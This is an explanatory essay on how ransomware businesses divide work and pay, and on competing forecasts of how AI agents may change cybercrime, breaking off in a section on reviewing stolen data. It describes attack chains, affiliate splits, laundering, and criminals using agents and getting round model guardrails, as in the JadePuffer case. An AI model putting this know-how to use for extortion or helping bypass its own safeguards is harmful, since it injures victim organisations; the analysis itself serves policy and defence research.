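# AI agents and the division of labour in cybercrime markets

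## Who does what in a ransomware business

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Most gangs also copy the victim's data first and threaten to publish it, a practice called double extortion. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023, according to *Showing the Receipts*, an academic study of ransom payments (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024).

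Several specialists usually share the work. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group called the operator develops the ransomware and runs the leak site, the payment system and the brand. Affiliates break into victims' networks, deploy the ransomware and keep a share of the ransom. Other people sell stolen logins, negotiate with victims or convert cryptocurrency into money the criminals can spend.

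An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) run in a loop with tools, so that it carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) explains how this loop works in agents that write software. The model writes a request, for example to read or change a file. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. An AI agent could take over part or all of a criminal's job, and the effect would depend on which job.

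### From lone hackers to bought services

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and used them to break into company and government networks. The web then brought a rush of newcomers, and Hughes and colleagues compare this next stage to a craft trade. Beginners worked as something like apprentices around a small core of experts, running tools they had not written and barely understood.

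Experts began to sell their tools. Customers found the tools hard to use, so a second market grew up for help with configuring and running them. Sellers then found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and selling them together with support as a service, a model known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Since the 2000s, this model has split single crimes into separate trades. Some groups specialise in access to compromised systems, while others rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Employers could give some of the steps to low-paid workers with almost no technical skill. Because buyers and sellers are mostly strangers, they rely on reputation and escrow.

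Hughes and colleagues add that criminals in this underground invent little but are good at adapting what others have built and organising work around it. Academics, security companies and governments discover most new classes of software flaw.

Reveton, an early ransomware service for affiliates, appeared around 2012. The first public leak site followed in 2019, and about 80 groups had opened one by the time *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied the ransomware group Conti. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands during 2025, according to *IOCTA 2026*, eucrim's summary of the agency's yearly assessment. These services compete for affiliates.

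### One attack, from stolen password to spendable money

If a company pays a $1 million ransom, the affiliate gets $700,000 and the operator $300,000 under the 70/30 split that Williams gives as typical in the opinion article *Acting in Self-Defense*. A ransom of that size is large but not rare. The payments that Cable and colleagues traced averaged $905,000, with a median of $254,000.

The chain often starts with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers. Singh (2026), in *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service*, reports that the goods on sale now often include live sessions, which the buyer can take over after the real user has logged in. Initial access brokers use such data to sell entry to compromised networks. They also break in themselves, by exploiting known flaws that the owner has not patched and by guessing their way into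 badly configured services, according to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025). A broker who sells entry outright is paid before anyone knows whether the victim will pay the ransom.

The affiliate buys access to the victim's network or finds another way in, then gains administrator rights, spreads from the first machine to the rest of the network, copies the valuable data and sets off the encryption. Part of the work is reading the victim's documents. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) examined negotiations from LockBit, the most widely deployed ransomware in 2022, and found that affiliates cited victims' own insurance contracts and bank balances to support a demand.

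The operator provides the ransomware, the site used to threaten victims with publication of their data, the chat system for talking to victims and the tool that unlocks the files. Affiliates can switch operators. In one LockBit chat, a victim asked whom it was dealing with, since a rival service, RansomHub, had attacked it. The affiliate explained that he had moved to LockBit and brought the victim's data with him.

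The two sides then bargain over the ransom, each through a negotiator. The affiliate often negotiates for the attackers. Castaño and colleagues grouped the LockBit attackers' messages by meaning and found the same themes recurring: the opening demand, a free test decryption, bargaining over price, and threats to leak or destroy data. Some groups employ a specialist. According to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025), the negotiator for Black Basta, a group active from 2022 to early 2025, likely earned a salary plus 1% of each ransom. The same negotiator advised keeping demands just under $1 million, because victims could then get emergency funding approved more easily.

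Most victims bring in an outside incident-response team, and those who consider paying often hire a professional negotiator. The negotiator assesses alternatives to paying, such as restoring from backups. They also bargain over the amount and can buy and send the cryptocurrency.

Under a 70/30 split of a $1 million ransom, the affiliate receives $700,000 and the operator $300,000. LockBit advertised an 80/20 split, which would give the operator $200,000. Castaño and colleagues found support for this rate on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, where 16 of the 19 LockBit ransom addresses that had received money sent between 19% and 20% to a separate address that the operator controlled. Conti kept from 5% to 40%, most often 20%, in the split payments that Gray and colleagues confirmed. Operators also seem to give affiliates a larger share of larger ransoms.

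The affiliate still has to pay for access and any helpers, then cash out by turning the proceeds into money that nobody can trace or seize. Launderers charge a percentage. Analyst1 describes exchangers who take cryptocurrency, keep their fee and deliver banknotes. One Black Basta member sent the group's leader 3.4 bitcoin, then worth about $128,000, and asked for 12 million roubles in cash, which the leader agreed to arrange. Many criminals take less trouble, and only 42% of the ransom addresses that Cable and colleagues studied sent money to a mixer, a service that pools coins to hide their origin.

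A chain like this has bottlenecks, which are roles or steps whose limited capacity caps the output of the whole chain. Suppose a group can break into twenty companies a month but can negotiate with only five. Faster break-ins would not raise its income, but a second negotiator could double it. Hughes and colleagues count automating dull work, such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers, among the main obstacles many criminal businesses must overcome to grow.

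### How skilled affiliates are

Ransomware affiliates rent the ransomware and the extortion machinery, but they still have to get through the victim's network. The service spares them from writing encryption software and running a leak site, which take different skills from intrusion. Writers on ransomware nonetheless often treat affiliates as people who need no skill. Williams calls the business a "low-barrier ecosystem" in which a rented toolkit, a stolen credential and a crypto wallet suffice, and says that affiliates can join in minutes. Joining may well be that quick, but Williams also says that affiliates conduct the intrusions and the negotiations. Gray and colleagues likewise say that affiliates compromise the victim, and associate them with spreading through the network and stealing data.

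Affiliates also bring their own methods. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that LockBit attacks varied significantly in technique because so many unconnected affiliates carried them out (quoted in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). Attacks would leave more uniform traces if the service did the hard part for its customers.

Affiliates vary widely in skill. Near the top is a prominent member of Evil Corp, an established Russian cybercrime group, whom British police identified as a LockBit affiliate, according to Computer Weekly's *Unmasked*. Near the bottom are the customers of a scheme that LockBit ran after police seized its systems in February 2024, which anyone could join for $777. Someone hacked LockBit's management panel in 2025 and published its database, in which Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts. The administrators had tagged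 62 of them "newbie" and only four "pentester", the industry's word for someone who tests networks by breaking into them. The tag may reflect how recently a user had joined as much as how skilled they were, but some of these users chose passwords like "Lockbit123". The scheme had set up 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for its invitations, and only 12 ever received money, though newcomers could also pay in Monero, which is harder to trace.

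Better evidence on ability comes from the earlier LockBit, at its height. The UK's National Crime Agency, in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, identified 194 affiliates from the seized systems, of whom 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Thirty-nine of the negotiators appear never to have received a ransom, and neither did the 75 affiliates who never negotiated, which leaves 80 people, about 41%, who earned anything. All 194 had access to the same service, so the ransomware cannot explain why only some succeeded. Skill probably explains a good part of the difference, although luck, victims' good backups and time since joining must account for some. One of the busiest affiliates, whom LockBit claimed to have expelled for attacking a children's hospital, went on to build 127 more attacks and open 50 negotiations.

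This spread matters for measuring uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI over what the same attacker would achieve without it. A novice (a would-be offender without working technical skill in intrusion or malware) starts from almost nothing, while the affiliate with 127 attacks already has a running business. The same agent may help one a lot and the other little, and an average over all "affiliates" would hide the difference.

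### Staff, pay and who keeps the money

Besides the LockBit database, two sets of internal chats show how ransomware groups operate. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's messages in February 2022, after the group declared support for the Russian government. Three years later, somebody using the name ExploitWhispers published about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, which former Conti members had founded.

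Conti looked like a mid-sized software company. Krebs on Security (2022), a security journalist's news site, reported that it had separate budgets for coders, testers, administrators, reverse engineers and the hackers who attacked corporate networks. A manager called Mango counted 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 on salary by the end of the month. Conti paid its staff twice a month. Gray and colleagues reproduce a budget in which Mango listed 81 people at a combined $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Commenters on Conti's job advertisements complained that the group was recruiting "galley slaves", and staff left so often that it hired constantly. Some recruits from ordinary job sites did not know they were working for criminals.

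These hackers were employees, so Conti did not leave every break-in to independent affiliates. Black Basta's own members carried out some attacks, and outside affiliates carried out others. The roles in the chain are therefore best understood as jobs that a group can fill with its own staff or outsource.

Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Black Basta*, matched 49 accounts in the Black Basta chats to specialised roles. Three accounts did little except recover passwords from stolen files. Others handled spam, servers, disguising malware, or publishing stolen data. Core members shared an office where they also ate and slept. The group was quick to adopt generative AI. The leader, known as gg, wrote 83,450 of the messages, roughly two in five. Analyst1 identifies gg as tramp, a Conti manager who had the largest personal income that Gray and colleagues could trace in that group,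 $1.2 million. Mango, also in Conti, came second with $470,000.

Pay followed control over the ransom. People who did repetitive work earned wages, and people close to the payment address took percentages.

| Group | Position | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Basta | Caller who pressures victims by telephone | $5 per answered call, $20–50 on a good day | Analyst1 |
| Conti | Most salaried staff | $1,000–2,000 a month | Krebs on Security |
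| Conti | Some coders | $5,000–10,000 a month | Krebs on Security |
| Black Basta | Negotiator | Salary plus 1% of each ransom | Analyst1 |
| Black Basta | Head of infrastructure | About 10–15% of a ransom | Analyst1 |
| Black Basta | Outside affiliate | About 80% of a ransom | Analyst1 |
| Black Basta | Leader | About 20% when an outside affiliate broke in, about 60% of one ransom when members did | Analyst1 |

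The 60% comes from a single payment of nearly $6 million in May 2024. The leader passed on about $2.4 million of it for the others who took part. The leader also paid salaries, so some of the remainder will have gone on costs.

A ransomware operator who takes a small share of many ransoms can earn more than an affiliate who keeps a large share of a few. According to Tech Monitor, the US Justice Department estimated that LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, made more than $100 million from a 20% share, which implies that victims paid at least $500 million. Over the same years, more than half of the affiliates in the British count had paid to join but earned nothing.

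Replacing junior staff with software would probably save little money directly, since a Black Basta caller cost at most $50 a day. The gain might instead come from reliability. Conti repeatedly lost control of infected computers, each a possible source of ransom, because someone forgot to pay for a server or a web address. Mango complained in August 2021 that the group sometimes left victims waiting half a day for an answer, which made its affiliates nervous.

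### What the evidence leaves out

Leaked records give the best view of pay and hierarchy, but they cover only the channels that somebody copied. Conti's members asked for wages in the leaked chat but dealt with victims in a separate portal, so the chat mentions many salaries and few ransoms. In the addresses from the leak alone, expenses exceed income. Flare (2025), a threat-intelligence company, noticed that several Black Basta members fall silent around the end of June 2024 for no apparent reason, and suspects that messages are missing. Leakers also have motives. ExploitWhispers claimed to be punishing Black Basta for attacking Russian banks, but analysts at the security firm Intel 471 could not substantiate any such attacks, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. The LockBit panel covers December 2024 to April 2025, when the service was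 much diminished, so it offers little evidence about affiliates in the good years.

Forum posts cover far more people over a far longer time. Hughes and colleagues draw on an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat messages spanning over 15 years, but they say they study the underground scene rather than serious organised crime. Groups such as Black Basta did their daily work on private servers, and Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* calls forums and public chats just the tip of the iceberg. A closed group may therefore be using an AI tool that forum members show no interest in.

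Blockchain tracing gives the amounts and dates of payments without relying on what criminals choose to write, but it cannot show what a recipient did to earn the money. It also depends on a starting list of known addresses, many of which come from voluntary reports. Cable and colleagues extended their list mainly by following two groups of addresses that probably belonged to one professional negotiator for victims, and both groups became inactive in 2023. They set a minimum of one bitcoin for payments found this way, which excludes small ransoms and may be one reason why their average is well above that of Coveware, a company that handles ransomware incidents. Tracing can also miss much of a group's income. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million to Conti over the group's whole existence, while Chainalysis, with private data, found $180 million for 2021 alone. Money that leaves Bitcoin is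 even harder to trace. Some LockBit affiliates offered a discount of around 20% for payment in Monero, and Europol has noted the use of privacy-focused coins and offshore exchange services to launder ransoms, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*.

Incident reports, which investigators write after examining a victim's systems, are most informative about how the intruders got in and what they did next. Investigations begin only when a victim asks for help, and many victims prefer to keep quiet. Underreporting is probably why the first estimate of ransoms paid in 2020, $350 million, later rose above $900 million. Investigators also cannot see the attackers' payroll, and the traces on a network may not show whether a person or a program chose each step.

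Researchers sometimes count the names on leak sites to fill the gap. Those lists mostly leave out victims who paid, and Yoshikawa and colleagues found many Japanese victims in Black Basta's chats whose cases had never become public. The lists also contain padding. After the police action, LockBit republished old victims and took credit for attacks that used other groups' ransomware. Sophos' *LockBit in action* describes how, even before the police action, many of LockBit's claims to have published data were false because of storage problems. In some cases, there may have been no stolen data to publish.

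## Three forecasts of how agents will change the market

Researchers disagree about how agents will change the cybercrime market. Some expect more attackers, because AI supplies the skill that novices lack. Others expect the market to keep its structure while the people already in it get more done. A third group expects fewer people in each attack, with one criminal using agents to do work that criminals now buy from specialists.

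### Wider entry

One forecast is that more people will enter the market because agents reduce the need for skill. On this view, many people would extort money online if they knew how, but most never learn enough to break into a company. AI models have much of that knowledge and can apply it step by step for the price of a subscription. Guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit harmful requests, stop some of these users, but a skilled criminal can get round them and sell the result to people who cannot. The number of attackers should then rise if lack of skill was the main thing holding would-be offenders back.

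Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) says that as AI tools become more accessible, criminals can get started more easily, work at larger scale and increasingly commit crimes without taking a direct part in them. Newcomers could also join public ransomware services, which let almost anyone sign up. The report draws on intelligence from investigations Europol supported in 2025, but gives no figure for how many newcomers AI has brought in.

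The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more specific forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It rated how much AI would help different kinds of attacker with each task over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Task | Organised crime groups | Novice criminals |
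|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and tools for exploiting flaws | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Spreading through a network | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying out data | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC expected AI to help novices most with deceiving people and not at all with spreading through a network, which is a large part of a ransomware affiliate's job. Those ratings suggest AI would be more likely to turn a novice into a supplier of stolen logins than into an affiliate. NCSC also thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, again described the help to novices as uplift from a low base.

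More recent evidence suggests that less skilled attackers now use AI inside networks too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100 that combined the threat the user posed, the help the model could give and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Low- and mid-skilled users increasingly wanted help with live operations as well as preparation. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

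These figures show that risky use of AI extends well beyond experts, but not that novices gained more than experts did. The score reflects how dangerous an account's activity looked, not how much more the user achieved with Claude than they would have without it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig makes the bolder claim that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially carry out an attack like JadePuffer, in which a lone hacker used agents for most of the work. Another analyst pointed out that the model may have invented the bitcoin address in that attack. If so, no ransom could have reached the attacker, and a novice might never have noticed the mistake.

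If the wider-entry forecast is right, the number of attackers should grow faster than the number of attacks per attacker. Many attackers should have no earlier record on forums or in ransomware services.

### The same structure, more productive

Hughes and colleagues coined "vibercrime" for a future in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their businesses change little. The term comes from "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to a model in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code. Skilled programmers would see modest gains, partly offset by time spent checking the model's code. One programmer might maintain software for several criminal groups.

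Vibercrime is meant as the minimal case, but its definition covers more than saved time. It includes the possibility that AI might bring in newcomers who flood the market with fragile products they do not understand, or even sharply cut the staff needed to start and expand a criminal business. The definition therefore overlaps with both rival forecasts. Hughes and colleagues concluded more narrowly, from forum discussions up to July 2026, that skilled offenders gain while novices mostly do not.

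Their explanation is that code was never very scarce. A novice can already get a working script, a website template or a rented service, and sellers often give scripts away once they become less effective. AI therefore has to improve on cheap tools that already work. To get better results from a model, users must know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong, which takes skill that novices lack. Novices do better with the script, while AI saves experienced programmers time they would have spent looking up errors.

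Even if AI did bring in more people, they might not earn much. Hughes and colleagues use a model of criminal innovation from earlier work by Ross Anderson and others, in which getting past the barriers to entry is only the first step. Offenders then have to find a way to grow, overcome bottlenecks and cope with defenders. Growth eventually stops at saturation, when too many offenders compete for the same victims or resources.

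In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl add a reason why criminals may not adopt a new technology. Criminals want profit and have little interest in novelty for its own sake. So many organisations are poorly protected that attackers effectively never run out of victims, and changing a method that works takes time and adds risk. Criminals therefore tend to change their business when income falls, for example because victims have improved their defences, and seldom just because a new tool has arrived.

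The history of ransomware gives this argument some support. When ransomware became a major business in the late 2010s, many of its elements had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade, but the way attackers did business was new. They switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations that could afford larger ransoms, ran the attacks by hand and tailored each demand to the victim. They also specialised, organised themselves more like companies and built brands that helped victims trust them to keep a bargain. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to cash out.

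Lyne and MacColl also doubt that more break-ins would bring in much more money. When the Cl0p group used a single software flaw to compromise data relating to more than a thousand victims, there were signs that it had trouble managing them all. An agent that found still more victims would have made that problem worse. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to speed up particular steps, and suggest that analysing stolen data could become a new specialist service in the market. They think criminals are unlikely to adopt autonomous ransomware widely unless existing methods become much less profitable, though they do not dismiss the possibility.

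Cryptocurrency doesn't fit this argument well, because it was a new technology that gave criminals a new way to earn. Lyne and MacColl concede that criminals innovate when doing so raises profit. They also describe most criminals as followers, so if one group visibly earned more with agents, others might copy it even while older methods were still profitable. A newcomer also has no existing income to protect, and so risks little by trying an agent.

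Under this forecast, the same kinds of people will probably keep working in the same trades, with each person handling more work. Any larger change will probably follow a fall in ransom income, whether or not a more capable model is released around the same time.

### Fewer hands

Hughes and colleagues also describe a most extreme case, the Stand-Alone Complex, in which agents can do the work of a whole criminal gang. The name refers to the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, where crime waves seem to come from nowhere. One person could use agents to run a business that now depends on several suppliers, or buy the whole package on a forum as a source of passive income. Hughes and colleagues use the scenario to look for early signs of large-scale automation and to ask what would limit it, and they say they do not intend it as a prediction.

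People would still have work in the Stand-Alone Complex, because improvised tools break and police and technology companies keep changing their defences. The remaining administrative and maintenance jobs would need less skill, and prestige would return to individual hackers who were good at directing AI. Hughes and colleagues also expect more conflict between criminals, since faster automated businesses would compete for the same infected machines, servers, payment channels and customers.

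Hilt and McArdle, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, expect agents to take over much of the work of coordinating separate suppliers. They call this a move from "Cybercrime-as-a-Service" to "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick". Specialised agents would carry out the tasks, and a coordinating program would plan the attack, direct the agents and change the plan when something failed. The agents and the program would both draw on a store of stolen information and records of past attacks.

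Hilt and McArdle expect the change to happen in stages. First, AI speeds up existing crimes. Later, marketplaces for criminal agents appear, along with programs to coordinate the agents. In the long term, criminal leaders design and teach AI systems instead of running attacks themselves, and some operations continue without their creators. The change could be sudden. Hilt and McArdle expect criminals to rush to adopt agents once older methods pay less and a leading group has shown that agents are profitable, and they cite cryptocurrency as the precedent.

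Hilt and McArdle agree with Lyne and MacColl that falling income pushes criminals to change, but the two pairs disagree about whether income is falling enough. Hilt and McArdle say that ransomware already succeeds less often because of better defences and business practices, while Lyne and MacColl say that proven ransomware methods remain more profitable than the alternatives.

Suppose an affiliate pays a broker $1,000 for access to a network, and an agent can find an equally good way in for $400. The affiliate would save $600 by dropping the broker. But the broker can use agents too, and may be able to spread the setup cost over many sales. If the broker can now charge $300, the affiliate should keep buying on price alone. Cheaper work is therefore not enough to favour doing it in-house. Avoiding the trouble of finding sellers and agreeing terms, and the risk of fraud, must also be worth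 more to the affiliate than the $100 difference.

McArdle has since made a testable forecast for 2027. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, Coker (2026) reports McArdle's prediction, made at a conference in Dublin, that AI will let attackers find and exploit weak systems so quickly that ready-made access will lose value. Brokers would then instead offer ransomware groups help with gaining higher privileges inside a network. McArdle also expects more ransomware groups to appear, after which large groups will often acquire small ones for their technology or affiliates. Coker reports that the overall process of a ransomware attack has not changed so far.

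Some criminals already manage without most outside suppliers. Europol describes closed ransomware groups, such as Cl0p and Play, that write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out their own attacks. Their members have probably worked together for years. If the fewer-hands forecast is right, agents will let a much smaller or newer group work without most outside suppliers too.

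Europol says that leaked ransomware code and AI tools for assembling code already help criminals create their own versions, which contributes to the turnover of ransomware brands. But it also says that criminals turn to ransomware services because leak sites and the systems for handling stolen data take a lot of resources to run. An affiliate who can easily make ransomware would still need these sites and systems.

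Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this forecast, and Hilt and McArdle end their article by recommending the company's products. They support the forecast with demonstrations they built themselves, including one that sorts stolen data and drafts extortion emails. Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because researchers have more expertise and resources than criminals, and an older method may be cheaper.

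### Who gains, and who does the work

The three forecasts mix the question of whether novices or skilled offenders gain more from AI with the question of whether criminals will keep buying work from specialists or do it themselves. Any answer to the first question is compatible with any answer to the second.

| | Criminals still buy from specialists | One person or group does the work |
|---|---|---|
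| Novices gain more | Novices rent AI tools that skilled criminals have prepared, as NCSC expects | Someone with no ransomware skills runs a whole attack, as Morin thinks possible |
| Skilled offenders gain more | Affiliates, brokers and programmers each work faster, as RUSI expects | An experienced affiliate stops using the broker and the operator |

Several writers hold more than one of these views. Hilt and McArdle expect agents to replace purchased services, and also expect people with limited technical skills to run large campaigns. Buying and selling would continue in the marketplaces they describe for criminal agents. A criminal might replace several human suppliers with one seller of agents, and depend more on that seller than on any of the previous suppliers.

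Evidence that agents reduce the number of people an attack needs is easy to confuse with evidence that they help novices. A lone hacker who completes an attack with agents shows that the work needs fewer people, but the case is evidence about novices only if investigators also know how skilled the hacker was. Anthropic's account data have a different gap, because they cover what users asked Claude to do but not what the same users bought from other criminals.

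### Where the forecasts part

Each forecast assumes that something different is scarce. The forecast of wider entry assumes that skill is scarce, so an agent that can break into networks should lead to more crime. Lyne and MacColl think criminals already have enough access, and Hughes and colleagues think the main constraint is the dull work of running the business. If either view is right, better break-ins alone would add little. Hilt and McArdle think the effort of coordinating suppliers matters more.

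Observers also disagree about what agents can do in practice. In May 2025, NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. A year later, Europol wrote that criminals had begun using systems capable of carrying out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, although the same report calls the use of agents in fraud a developing trend. Accounts of the JadePuffer attack differ too. Sysdig emphasises how much of it the agents did, while Lyne and MacColl emphasise that a human chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage.

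The fewer-hands forecast depends on agents being reliable over a whole attack. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete a ten-step attack only about 35% of the time if nobody corrects its mistakes. Such an agent could still save a skilled affiliate many hours, because the affiliate can step in when it fails, but a novice may not notice the failure.

Who gains most from AI depends on whether gains are measured by the new ability to attack or by the number of added victims. If AI takes a novice from no successful attacks a year to one, and an experienced affiliate from twenty to thirty, the novice has become an attacker, as the forecast of wider entry predicts, but the affiliate has added ten times as many victims. Which change matters more to the public depends on how many such novices there are.

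The forecasts also differ on whether criminals can do without trust. A criminal who uses an agent for a step avoids the risk that a human supplier will cheat or inform on them. But the criminal may still have to buy the agent from someone, and in 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw more forum scams offering fake access to Claude. Victims also need some reason to believe that paying will help, and an unknown attacker working alone has no brand to reassure them.

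Finally, the forecasts imply different splits of the money. Wider entry would bring ransomware operators more customers, while an unchanged market should keep the usual split. If attacks need fewer people, experienced affiliates might leave and keep the operator's cut, unless large groups absorb them, as McArdle expects. But they may gain little by leaving. Qilin, a dominant ransomware service in 2025, already gives affiliates 80–85% of each ransom, according to Europol. An affiliate who left would gain at most another 20% and would have to replace everything the operator provided.

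## Which roles limit how much crime gets done

How much an agent adds to crime depends on which part of the work is scarce. Suppose that each week a ransomware group can get into 50 networks, complete 10 intrusions, review the stolen data of 4 victims, negotiate with 6 and cash out 8 ransoms. If every attack has to go through all five steps, the group finishes 4 attacks a week.

| Step | Weekly capacity | With ten times more access | With twice as much data review |
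|---|---|---|---|
| Network accesses | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Intrusions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviews of stolen data | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Negotiations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cash-outs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Attacks completed | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Access to ten times as many networks would not raise output, because the group already has more than it can use. Doubling data review would raise output to 6, where negotiation would become the bottleneck. If the group then doubled negotiation too, output would rise to 8 before levelling off again.

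Real groups are more flexible than the model and can skip the review and make a cruder demand, or move people between jobs. Many victims also refuse to pay, so fewer cases reach the last step. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) reports that 34% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2023. At that rate, six negotiations a week would produce about two ransoms, and most of the group's cash-out capacity would go unused. The model also treats all victims as equally valuable, which they are not.

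Outsiders rarely see a criminal group's capacities, so they have to infer what is scarce from prices, what criminals struggle to buy, and where work piles up.

### Access

Low prices for stolen logins have long supported RUSI's view that access is not scarce. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites an underground offer of bank logins with a face value of $10 million for $500. That was only an asking price, and a login for one person's bank account is worth much less to an extortionist than access to a company's network.

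GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes a recent case that is closer to ransomware. A group called TeamPCP compromised widely used software tools and collected over 300 GB of data, including credentials for other companies' systems. It had plenty of access but needed other people to exploit it. TeamPCP made money through partnerships with ransomware affiliates and did not encrypt victims' data itself.

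Getting into a well-protected company can take much more money and time. Coveware contrasts an attacker who reuses a leaked password to steal one file from a one-person business with one who pays $500,000 for a previously unknown software flaw and then spends four weeks working through the target's network.

Much of the work of gaining access to computer systems involves text or code, such as writing deceptive messages, sorting stolen logins and looking for flaws in software. The work also suits an agent because it is easy to check whether the agent has gained access.

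### Intrusion

Once inside a network, the attacker has to gain control of the important machines, which takes skilled people a lot of time. Coveware regards encryption attacks as the most laborious form of extortion for this reason. Skilled intruders could make money doing other work, and an attack may need several intruders, each of whom takes a share of the ransom.

GuidePoint's counts suggest that experienced intruders are scarcer than ransomware brands. In the second quarter of 2026, 91 groups posted victims, the most GuidePoint had recorded. It began tracking 25 new groups that quarter and declared only five defunct. But it expects only about a third of the groups that start in its "emerging" tier to become established, and it says a well-defended organisation is far less likely to fall victim to a new group than to an established one.

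Some new groups grow very fast. The Gentlemen claimed 35 victims in their first quarter, 182 in their second and 277 in their third. According to GuidePoint Security, such fast early growth usually means that experienced operators and affiliates are behind the new name. Groups also fail for reasons other than lack of skill. The most consistent causes GuidePoint found were loss of affiliates, abandoned infrastructure and internal disputes.

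Once inside a network, an intruder spends much of the time issuing commands and reading the results, which a language model can do. Judgement matters more at this stage than in getting in, because the intruder has to work out which machines the business depends on and which actions might alert the defenders. One mistake can lose the group its access to the whole network. If agents could do this work reliably, they would save the group some of its most expensive labour. The best evidence on whether agents can do it comes from attacks that criminals have already run with them.

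### Malware development

Ready-made malware is cheap. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, studied what criminals bought on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Their data covered about 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions. They labelled 1,500 listings by hand, trained a classifier to sort the rest and used buyers' feedback to estimate sales. The table lists some of the categories that criminals might buy for their own operations.

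| Category | Listings | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 |
| Tools for exploiting flaws | 115 | $17,603 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |
| Customer support | None found | None |

Malware brought in less than $58,000 over the whole period, at a median asking price of $5.45. Ransomware was among the best-selling kinds.

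Low malware revenue on anonymous markets might mean that good malware was plentiful, or that people sold it elsewhere. van Wegberg and colleagues expected these markets to suit standard goods that any seller could supply. A group that needed something complex would more likely build it or deal privately with a developer. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of the price of the best tools.

They do suggest that something other than code kept people out of ransomware. The FBI put ransomware's profits at more than $1 billion in 2016, and the main parts of a ransomware business seemed to be on sale. If buying the parts had been enough, we would expect many more people to have bought them. Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks remained in steps that criminals could not easily outsource.

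The history of Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, supports this. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 study by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how Zeus originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After someone leaked the source code, the code was free and the market for the program disappeared, but customers began paying a monthly fee for someone to configure and maintain it.

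Extortionists also need encryption less than they used to. *Extortion Activity No Longer Requires Encryption for Payment* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that attackers used encryption in 78% of the extortion cases the team handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more between 2021 and 2024. A group that only steals data doesn't have to maintain encryption software or manage keys.

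Writing malware is almost entirely coding, so it is an obvious job for an agent. Writing ransomware faster would do little for affiliates, who already get it from the operator. Operators might gain more, because they have to keep changing their malware as defenders learn to recognise it.

### Reviewing stolen data

Ransomware groups often copy far more data than they can read. RUSI says they take entire databases with automated scripts, then lack the people, the knowledge and sometimes the English to find the valuable parts. Harper (2026), in *Leak Bazaar*, an analysis for Flare, likewise argues that refining stolen data is often the bottleneck, since many attackers can take terabytes but fewer can turn them into something a buyer wants. A company's financial database may be worth a lot, but an attacker may first have to rebuild the software environment needed to read it.

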